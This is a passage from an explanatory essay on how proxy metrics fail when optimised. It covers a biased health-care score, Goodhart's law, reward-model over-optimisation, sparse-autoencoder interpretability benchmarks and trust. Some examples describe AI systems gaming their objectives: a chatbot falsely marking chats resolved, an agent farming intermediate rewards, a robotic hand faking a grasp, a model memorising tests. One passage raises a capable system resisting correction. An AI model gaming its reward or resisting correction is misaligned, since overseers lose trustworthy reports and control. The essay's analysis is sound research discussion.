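The software's manufacturer, Optum, repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. In a press report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Optum said it appreciated the work but called the researchers' conclusion "misleading". New York regulators told Optum's parent company,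 UnitedHealth Group, to show the software was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. The researchers offered free help removing bias from other health-care algorithms, as NIHCM's *Research Insights* reports.

### Words that people dispute

Medical need is a fairly clear idea compared with fairness, which Jacobs and Wallach call an essentially contested construct. The term comes from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who applied it in the 1950s to concepts such as art and democracy. Two people can know the same facts about a country's elections and still disagree about how democratic it is. One may care most about whether voters can remove a government, and the other about how much ordinary people take part in decisions. Both can give good reasons, and a dictionary can't settle their disagreement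 because it is about what should count as democracy.

Words like "fair" are hard to turn into a measure partly because they evaluate as well as describe. Calling a bus timetable unfair describes who loses out and also criticises the result. Suppose a city defines a timetable as fair if average journey times in any two districts differ by less than five minutes. A cleaner who has lost her night bus can accept the figures and still ask whether the timetable is fair. Her question makes sense, so the definition has left out part of what the word means. The city could instead define a fair timetable as one that places burdens where they should fall. She may well agree with that, but a computer can't score a timetable that way until someone specifies where the burdens should fall.

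"Trustworthy" raises the same problem. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and concluded that trustworthiness is a contested concept, shaped by whoever has the power to define it. It also notes that some researchers use the word for a property of a system and others for how users perceive the system. A score for one could rise while a score for the other fell.

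People can measure a disputed concept for a stated purpose. Some research traditions require agreement on what a construct means before anyone measures it, while others require only that builders say which meaning they are using. Jacobs and Wallach find the second approach more practical because people often need to measure things they disagree about. The city could publish its figure as a measure of how equal journey times are between districts. Critics could then check the figure's accuracy and argue separately about whether that kind of equality matters most. Jacobs and Wallach see that argument as a debate about values, and they say that conducting it through formulas makes it harder for the people affected to take part.

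The health-care score predicted future spending about equally accurately for Black and White patients, but it was a biased measure of illness. Even a perfect measure of illness might not find the patients whom the programme would help most. Once a hospital states its purpose, others can test whether the score serves it. But someone still has to choose that purpose, and the insurer, the doctor and the patient may each want a different one.

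## What optimisation does to a proxy

The hospital's spending score was a poor guide to illness before anyone tried to raise it, but other proxies are good guides until a person or program starts selecting whatever scores highest. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people try to use it to control something (*Embedded Agency*, 2019). The better-known version of Goodhart's law comes from Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

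The damage from optimising a proxy depends on the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard a process searches for whatever scores highest. Picking the best of a million programs applies far more pressure than picking the better of two.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Noise in a measurement is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. Suppose a team times 1,000 versions of a program once each and keeps the fastest. That version is probably fast, but it probably also had a lucky run, so it will usually be slower when the team times it again.

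In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example involving a reward model, which is trained on human ratings to predict which outputs people prefer. If raters usually preferred longer answers, the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. A language model trained to raise those scores can then produce very long answers to questions that need short ones, a problem the researchers had seen in other experiments.

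Causal Goodhart occurs when raising the proxy doesn't affect the goal, although the two are correlated. Careful programmers tend to write both readable code and detailed notes about each change. If a manager has a language model expand the notes, the code is no easier to read.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different aims exploits the proxy. Suppose a shop pays its chatbot supplier for every conversation marked "resolved". The supplier can earn more by having the chatbot mark any conversation "resolved" after a minute of silence.

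An online commentary, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and that including it makes the law very broad. Almost every measure contains some noise, so the broader law applies to almost every measure, even though noise alone often does limited damage.

### Choosing the best of 1,000

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate programs and wants the one with the highest quality. She can't observe quality directly, only a proxy:

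proxy = goal + error

Suppose the goal and the error are independent and each has a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The highest of 1,000 draws from this distribution averages 3.24, so choosing by the goal itself would yield a program about 3.2 standard deviations above average.

The proxy is the sum of the goal and the error, so its variance is 1 + 1 = 2 and its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest proxy score is therefore 1.41 × 3.24 = 4.58 on average. The goal and the error have the same distribution and count equally in the proxy, so on average each contributes half of that score. This puts the chosen program about 2.3 standard deviations above average in quality.

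The developer loses almost a third of the possible gain, and the winner's true value is only half its score. But she still does far better than if she chose at random, and a larger search helps. With a million candidates, the same method yields about 3.4.

Gao and colleagues show that the goal's share of a high proxy score is the goal's variance divided by the combined variance of goal and error. If the goal's standard deviation is 1 and the error's is 3, that share is one tenth, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 options has a goal value of about 1.0 on average.

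The result changes if very large errors are more common. Suppose the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*², for any *x* of at least 1. Half the errors are below 1.42, but one in a hundred is above 10 and one in ten thousand is above 100. Among 1,000 candidates, the largest error will typically be around 38, while the best program's quality is still only about 3.2. The program with the largest error therefore almost always gets the highest proxy score, whatever its quality. The expected gain in quality falls below a tenth of a standard deviation, and with 100,000 candidates it falls below a hundredth. A benchmark could behave this way if a rare bug produced enormous scores.

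An error like this is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of the contrast for errors that are independent of the goal. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, selecting for ever higher proxy scores eventually brings the goal's expected value back to its average before selection. If the error's tail is light enough, the expected value keeps rising without limit, provided the goal itself has no upper limit.

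A common safeguard also fails when rewards are heavy-tailed. Developers often penalise a language model for moving far from its original behaviour, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every output the same probability. If a model behaves normally except that one output in a thousand wrongly scores a million points, its average reward rises by about 1,000 points, although its behaviour has barely changed. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, the average can be arbitrarily high while the divergence stays arbitrarily close to zero.

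They also tested two openly available reward models and found scores broadly consistent with light tails. One test, on random strings of text, was ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the researchers could search only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

### When the error depends on the goal

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Selection can do harm only if the proxy's error depends on the goal. If the error is independent, choosing by the proxy cannot be worse on average than choosing at random, because better quality can only improve a program's chance of being chosen.

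This can easily happen in software. A program that has memorised the answers to a set of tests will pass them all and fail at everything else. The error in its test score, as a measure of quality, is large because its quality is low.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. They find that when the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, selection keeps raising the goal, whatever their correlation. They call this case benign because the goal still rises even though the proxy becomes less and less informative among the top candidates.

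They then construct an example with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the goal is smallest. Stronger selection drives the expected goal towards its minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a heavier tail isn't always worse once the error and the goal are linked. A single constructed example can't show how common such cases are.

Even with light tails, stronger selection on a proxy can fail to find the best candidates. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is exact for unusually good and bad candidates but noisy for middling ones. The noise averages to zero at every level of quality, but almost all of the very highest scores belong to middling candidates with large errors.

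### Qualities left out of the objective

So far the developer has only chosen among fixed candidates. A worker or an AI system can also move effort from one part of the job to another. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) used this to explain why firms often pay fixed wages even when they could measure output well and workers would respond strongly to bonuses.

Suppose a programmer writes new features, which her employer can count, and documentation, which it can't assess. On a fixed salary, she is willing to do a reasonable amount of work and divides her time as the employer asks. If the employer adds a bonus for each feature, every hour she spends on documentation costs her money, so she shifts her time to features. If features are worthless without documentation, the best contract has no bonus.

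This result assumes that an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other, that she does some work without a bonus, and that she has no strong preference between the tasks. If writing documentation made the features easier to write, a bonus for features could lead her to do more of both. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes specifying rewards for AI systems as closely related to this kind of incentive problem.

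In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a machine acting for a person who cares about several attributes and wants more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum. The machine's objective covers only some of them, and nobody changes it while the machine optimises it as far as possible. If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the machine could score higher by shifting resources from an omitted attribute to one in the objective.

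Their example is a recommendation feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designer values their sum, but limited space and attention cap the sum of their squares at 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The machine optimises only revenue and engagement. If each pair changes together, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, then falls as the machine continues. If diversity and well-being can drop to zero, revenue and engagement finish at about 7.1 each and the total is 14.1, lower than at the start.

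The loss can be much greater if the omitted attributes can fall further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss has no limit under two conditions. Increasing any attribute must eventually become impossible or not worth the resulting loss in the others, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Their model doesn't cover attributes that don't compete for resources. For example, clear variable names don't slow down most compiled programs, because the compiler discards them, so optimising speed gives no reason to add or remove them.

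Adding a reward to an objective can also cause problems. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a proxy that gives a small reward for reaching a useful intermediate step, as if that step were valuable in itself. Suppose a coding agent gets 100 points for each release, which takes 50 hours, and 5 points for each hour spent improving its testing tools. Releases earn an average of 2 points an hour, so the agent scores more by improving its tools forever and releasing nothing.

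### Experiments with reward models

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation of reward models, using language models from the GPT-3 family. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. Finally, they optimised answers against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

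They applied pressure in two ways. One was best-of-*n*, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The other was reinforcement learning. In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and the gold score starting at zero, the curves they fitted were:

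- Best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes them. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose the curve's form using values of *n* up to 1,000, then tested its predictions up to 60,000. This test is better evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen.

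Larger reward models and more training data generally led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Penalising KL divergence had roughly the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Independent normal noise cannot explain why the gold score fell, since it only makes gains smaller. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart, because optimisation produced answers unlike those the reward models were trained on. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on the goal, but they acknowledge that the reward models in the 2022 experiments may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

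The main limitation is that the gold score itself came from a model. The experiments measured how far a small model's score diverged from a large model's, but not whether the large model captured what people wanted. They also left out cases where human raters choose an answer that only appears good.

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods too when GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

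Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the best achievable score depends on the amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theory predicts that the peak gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root grows very slowly, rising only about 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model.

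Their theory also implies that a developer with few comparisons should stop optimising early, while one with many can safely go further. The researchers have not yet tested this with human preferences.

### When a proxy stays useful

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use the mathematics of Goodhart's law to argue that every trained system departs somewhat from what its developers intended, and that under strong optimisation the harmful form of the law is plausibly the default. Because nobody can locate in advance the point where optimisation becomes harmful, they call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI.

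A developer who knows nothing about the error can't assume it is harmless, but the mathematics doesn't show that every metric fails when optimised. Independent noise with light tails only makes the gains smaller, and heavy-tailed noise that is independent of the goal leaves the result no better or worse than a random choice. Serious harm requires something more, such as errors that are largest for bad candidates or omitted qualities that compete with the measured ones.

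Some proxies have almost no error to exploit. When AlphaEvolve searched for a way to multiply two matrices with fewer multiplications, the number of multiplications was the goal itself, and a computer could check whether each procedure gave the right answer. The system therefore couldn't raise its score by getting worse at the task, however hard it searched.

Developers can also protect what the proxy leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the machine keeps every omitted attribute constant, a higher score on a suitable proxy still means a real improvement. Willison's 974 tests did part of this by checking that the program still worked as the agent made it faster. Alternatively, a person can tell the machine to optimise the attributes that matter most at the moment, and revise the list before the others have fallen far. This works in the model if the machine changes the world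 slowly enough and doesn't waste resources. Both approaches are hard to apply when nobody knows what the objective leaves out.

Limiting the size of rewards prevents a few extreme errors from dominating. Researchers who train systems on Atari video games often limit every change in score to between −1 and 1. But Kwa and colleagues point out that the same limit would remove any incentive for a stock-trading program to take account of huge gains and losses.

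A developer who can measure the goal from time to time doesn't need to know in advance when the proxy will stop tracking it. She can collect fresh human ratings during training and stop when they get worse, or use them to train a new reward model. Maier and colleagues worry that a sufficiently capable system might do irreversible damage or resist correction before anyone stops it. Ratings also help only if the raters can recognise a good result. In an earlier experiment that Gao and colleagues cite, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball without doing so.

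## Interpretability: scores for being understandable

Raters who see only a system's results can mistake a bad result for a good one, as they did with the robotic hand. They are more likely to notice the mistake if they can also see how the system reached its result, which is one reason people want interpretability. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) observes that people want it when the training objective doesn't cover everything that matters in use. Hiring software, for example, should be productive, ethical and legal, but its developers usually can't optimise ethics or legality directly.

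Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, likewise argue that people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. Software that sorts letters by postcode doesn't need them, because people have tested it thoroughly and trust it despite occasional errors. Researchers want interpretability because a score has left something out, but to compare methods they usually need a score for interpretability too.

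### Different readers and purposes

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. The definition does not specify which human, or how much time they have. A doctor at a bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may have days to study the same model. Readers may also differ in whether they want the reason for a single decision or the general pattern across thousands.

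Lipton concludes that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas. One is simulatability, meaning a person can work through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time. Another is decomposability, meaning each input and parameter makes sense on its own. A third concerns the training procedure, for instance whether anyone can prove that it will settle on a single solution. Explanations produced after the fact differ from these because they may be useful without revealing how the model works.

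A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Linear models, which multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results, have a reputation for being interpretable. Their training is well understood, but nobody can work through one with ten thousand inputs. A single weight can also mislead. In Lipton's example of a model that predicts flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age or a weak immune system. If they don't, vaccination may appear to raise the risk, because vulnerable people are more likely to get the vaccine.

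Lipton therefore asks anyone making a claim about interpretability to specify which meaning they are using. A developer can follow this advice and still lack an overall score, because the definitions don't determine how much weight to give simulatability relative to decomposability.

### Three levels of test

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of interpretability by how closely they resemble actual use. The most direct test has real users do the real task. For example, researchers can test whether explanations help doctors by providing them during diagnosis and counting the doctors' errors. A good test also compares the software's explanations with ones written by people. Such experiments are slow and expensive, and they take up experts' time.

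A cheaper option is to test people on a simplified task. Researchers might show volunteers two explanations and ask which is better, or give them an explanation and an input and ask what the model will output. They might also ask what change to the input would produce a different output. Volunteers don't need medical training, so researchers can recruit many more people, but the results may not carry over to a busy hospital.

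The third level uses a formula, such as the number of branches in a decision tree, and involves no people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the formula tracks something useful. They also accept it when methods are still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

An automated search that compares thousands of candidates overnight can realistically use only the third kind of test. The tests that are easiest to optimise are therefore the ones that least involve the people who need to understand the system.

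### Size, faithfulness and prediction

The simplest scores measure a model's size or its sparsity, meaning how few of its possible parts it uses. A model with three inputs is usually easier to follow than one with three hundred, but counting inputs doesn't measure whether they mean anything to the reader. Lipton notes that linear models often need heavily processed inputs to match the accuracy of neural networks, so even a short list of inputs may consist of obscure formulas. Counts are also hard to compare across types of model. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few typical examples.

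When a model is too large to follow, developers often explain it with a simpler one. They might take a refused loan application, alter it slightly in 100 ways, and fit a two-factor rule to the large model's decisions on those versions. If the rule matches 97 of the 100 decisions, it is 97% faithful for applications like the original, but it may fail for a very different applicant. Faithfulness also doesn't measure whether people can understand the explanation, since a complete copy of the large model would score 100%.

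An explanation can satisfy its reader without accurately describing how a model reached its output. Lipton warns that optimising explanations to satisfy people may produce plausible but misleading ones. Lipton's comparison is to college admissions decisions that cite "leadership" or "originality" but conceal discrimination. For similar reasons, rewarding a language model for how its written reasoning looks can make that reasoning less informative.

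Another proxy is how accurately a person can predict the model's output. This has the advantage of involving a person, but they may know exactly what the model will output without realising that the output is wrong.

### Experiments with apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether these abilities go together. They treated interpretability as a property that can't be measured directly and looked for signs of it in people's behavior. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model.

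In the first experiment, the researchers tested four versions of the model, with either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and with weights either visible or hidden. Participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. All four versions made the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

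People who saw the two-input model with visible weights were best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow it any more closely than people who saw the eight-input model with hidden weights. Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who saw the model's weights corrected the prediction less than people who didn't, even though seeing the bathroom weight might be expected to help them notice the problem. The result held in a second experiment, which scaled the prices down from New York levels to typical American ones.

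Later experiments suggest that the extra detail distracted people. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those shown the weights were better at correcting mistakes than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the difference between showing and hiding the weights essentially disappeared.

The results show that people's ability to predict a model is a poor proxy for their ability to catch its mistakes. A developer who chose the presentation with the best prediction score would have shown users the model's weights and made the largest error harder to spot. The participants were members of the public using a small model, so the results don't show that engineers would do better without access to a system's internals.

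### Splitting a network's activity into features

The weights of a modern language model don't fit on one screen. Many researchers instead try to identify the concepts that a model represents as it processes text. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that they train on the model's internal activity.

For each token (a word or part of a word), Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B produces a list of 2,304 numbers at each layer. A single number may respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers. Each concept corresponds to a direction, a pattern across the whole list, and only a few concepts are active at once.

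A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover those directions. Its encoder turns the 2,304 numbers into a much longer list, perhaps 73,728, almost all of them zero. Each entry is the strength of one feature. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results to rebuild the original activity. Ideally, one feature would be active for legal language, for example, and another for DNA sequences.

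In the standard version, training minimises:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the original activity, x̂ is the reconstruction, and z is the list of feature strengths. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by λ. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features, up to a fixed number.

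This objective contains no measure of meaning. Researchers hope that a few directions that reconstruct the activity well will also be the ones the model uses. In *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out that an autoencoder of unlimited size could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time. It would need a separate feature for every possible pattern of activity and would explain nothing.

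Less extreme failures can arise in ordinary training. Suppose a model represents "mammal" and "pig" as two perpendicular directions, and a text about a pig activates both with strength 1. If an autoencoder has one feature for each direction, their total strength is 2. If its "pig" feature points halfway between the two directions instead, that feature can rebuild the same activity alone, with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is smaller, so training favours a "mammal" feature that is inactive for pigs. Researchers call this feature absorption. A feature for words that start with S might be active for 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%. Better optimisation doesn't fix this, because the absorbed version scores better.

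### What the reconstruction scores leave out

Researchers commonly judge reconstructions by a score called loss recovered. They replace the language model's activity at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how well the model still predicts the next token. The formula is:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the model's normal prediction loss, where lower is better. H* is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activity, and H₀ is the loss when zeros replace it. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than zeros scores 0.

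Suppose the normal loss is 2, the loss with zeros is 10 and the loss with the reconstruction is 2.4. The score is (2.4 − 10) / (2 − 10), or a nearly perfect 0.95, even though a rise of 0.4 in the usual units means that the model typically gives the correct next token about a third less probability than before. The score is high because replacing the activity with zeros raises the loss so much.

Researchers usually present a new autoencoder design with a curve that plots reconstruction quality against sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues regard a good curve as "necessary but not sufficient". They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics. One design, Matryoshka, was slightly worse on the usual curve, and a researcher who looked only at that curve would have rejected it, but it did best on several tests of whether features correspond to separate concepts.

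*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reconstruction score can be a poor measure of whether an autoencoder has found the true directions in a model's activity. The researchers trained four autoencoder designs on artificial activity generated from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were common and others very rare, as seems to be the case in real models. All four designs reconstructed about 71% of the variation in the activity (the explained variance), but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions.

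The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43% of the true features. In an easier setting, where every feature was equally common, it recovered 99.9%, while another design found 3 of the 3,200. Sparse autoencoders can therefore recover true features under some conditions, but explained variance didn't distinguish the designs that did from those that didn't. When some features were more common than others, most of those recovered were the common ones. Common features account for most of the variation, so an autoencoder can score well while missing the rare ones.

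### Scoring explanations with a language model

An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe by hand, so researchers use a language model to describe them. The model reads passages in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description, such as "words about deadlines". A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new text.

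In detection, a common version, the model processes whole passages and predicts which ones activate the feature. Korznikov and colleagues used 100 passages for each feature, half of which activated it, and measured the share of correct answers. In fuzzing, the model receives text with particular tokens marked and predicts whether those tokens fit the description. In simulation, which is the oldest of the three and needs the most computation, the model predicts the feature's strength at every token.

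Detection and fuzzing are now popular because they are cheap. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) puts the cost of describing and scoring 1.5 million features at about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods that relied on commercial models. The combined detection and fuzzing score is only a moderately good proxy (correlation 0.61) for simulation, which is itself a proxy for whether a person would understand the feature.

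Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether a model must have learned something to get a high score. They tested Pythia models, which are transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They made copies with random parameters, trained autoencoders on the originals and the copies, and compared the fuzzing scores. For the largest model the scores overlapped, although the random copies had learned nothing about language. The gap was wider for smaller models.

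The scores did have some meaning, however, because they fell to about chance in a control that gave each token a new random list of numbers every time it appeared. In most of the random copies, a word always enters the network in the same form, so a feature can be active for that word alone. "Active for the word *the*" is then a correct description, but it describes the text rather than something the model has learned to compute.

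Heap and colleagues also found that one measure, how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens, did separate trained models from random ones. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features were becoming more abstract, but stayed low in random copies. This measure would still be a bad objective, because the control with meaningless inputs had a consistently high spread.

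### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised the autoencoder instead. One baseline fixed the feature directions at random values. Another did the same to the encoder, which largely determined when each feature would be active. A third started with random directions and let training change them only slightly. If the usual tests detect meaningful features, ordinary autoencoders should do much better than all three.

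| Test | Partly random baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Recognising a concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The concept test checks whether a single feature can identify, for example, positive reviews. In the editing test, researchers change feature strengths so that the language model places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French.

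The baselines are less random than these headline figures suggest. The third baseline, which generally came closest to the trained autoencoders, had considerable room to learn because it could turn each direction by up to 37 degrees. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given concept. A turn of that size can bring it to a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

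The stricter baselines did worse on some tests. With completely fixed directions, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for a trained autoencoder. In another design, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58. But on the concept test, fixed random directions and a trained autoencoder both scored 0.70 at one level of sparsity. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. Their results are strong evidence against relying on the concept test alone, and weaker evidence against the editing test.

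### Answering without the explanation

The passages used for scoring can also give away the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their scores. The site cuts each activating passage to 17 tokens around the point where the feature is strongest, so the peak is usually the ninth token. Chen tried a rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. Over 500 features it achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations. (Guessing gives 0.5.)

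Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the site's code. If the marks on the non-activating passages were placed at random instead, the rule would score 0.880. There is also little sign that the language models used the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. The published scores may therefore still reflect the explanations.

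When Chen trained a small scoring model on these passages, a version that never saw an explanation scored 83% as high as one that did. An automated search for better scoring models could therefore reward models that learn the format of the test, much as a coding model can memorise test answers.

Chen recommends publishing each score beside the best result that a rule can achieve without the explanation. Another check is to swap explanations between features. On passages cut at random positions, one commercial scoring model achieved a correlation of 0.331 when given the correct explanations and 0.013 when given swapped ones. The explanations therefore contained useful information about the features, although this test covered only 49 of them.

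### Replies and repairs

Sparse autoencoder researchers have mostly accepted the random-model results but dispute their implications. A comment in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, two of the researchers behind SAEBench, considered the results valid but partly caused by the scoring method. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may capture more from trained models than from random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation, not a judgment of the technique.

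Another reply is that autoencoders fail because researchers expect them to cover too much. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained autoencoders only on medical questions and answers. These explained roughly 15–20% more variance than general-purpose ones of the same size, and had features for specific concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. This fits the finding that autoencoders favour common features, because medical concepts that are rare in general text are common in medical text. O'Neill and colleagues also report human evaluations that support their interpretation, which matters because explained variance alone wouldn't establish that the features are real.

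To improve the metrics, Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, want to measure a feature's interpretability without first writing a description of it, because a low explanation score may mean either that the feature is confusing or that the language model described it badly. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that choices in the scoring procedure account for most of the variation in explanation scores, which makes scores from different studies hard to compare.

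*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides more realistic artificial data in which the true features are known. Some features occur together, and some occur only when a broader feature is active, as "pig" would with "mammal". The data are built to follow the theory behind sparse autoencoders, so a design that fails on them is unlikely to work on a real language model, though success on them doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. The artificial features also have no meaning in words, so researchers can't use them to check explanation scores.

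Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, then audited six of the tests in SAEBench, which he had helped create, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. At some settings, autoencoders scored lower on these two tests as training went on, as if training made them worse. The Matryoshka design had done best on tests that included these two, so the case for it now depends more on the others.

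The most reliable test in the audit was a new version of the concept test that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Even this test had difficulty separating close variants of the same design. When Chanin compared four such variants, only 7 of 34 metrics showed differences clearly larger than chance, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. Some of the steadiest metrics can therefore look good when most of the true features are missing.

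Interpretability is hard to score partly because nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model. *DECODE* (2026) notes that this leaves no objective standard for checking explanations, and proposes helping people investigate individual failures. Researchers can also judge sparse autoencoders by how well they do a specific job, such as removing dangerous biological knowledge from a model while leaving its other abilities intact. Success at that job is easier to check than interpretability in general, and it can be compared directly across tools. Karvonen and colleagues found that simpler methods outperformed sparse autoencoders on several SAEBench tasks.

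## Trust: why more of it is not always better

Few users of an AI system will look at its features or weights, so they have to judge from the outside whether to trust it. The company that sells the system usually hopes they will. The company could ask users how much they trust the system and train it to raise the average trust rating.

People can trust a system too much. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill recalls the investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their savings. She argues that "more trust is not an intelligent aim" and that people should instead aim to trust the trustworthy and no one else.

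### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

A person can rely on something without trusting it. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier describes Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who told the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down, because they were counting on his routine rather than his good will. Baier first defines trust as accepting that someone could harm you through ill will or indifference, while not expecting them to.

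*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier described breached trust as "betrayed, or at least let down". Later philosophers often took her to mean that every breach of trust is a betrayal. On either reading, people can rely on a navigation app but cannot trust it, because it has no good will. They can still trust the company behind it, since Baier's account covers firms as well as people.

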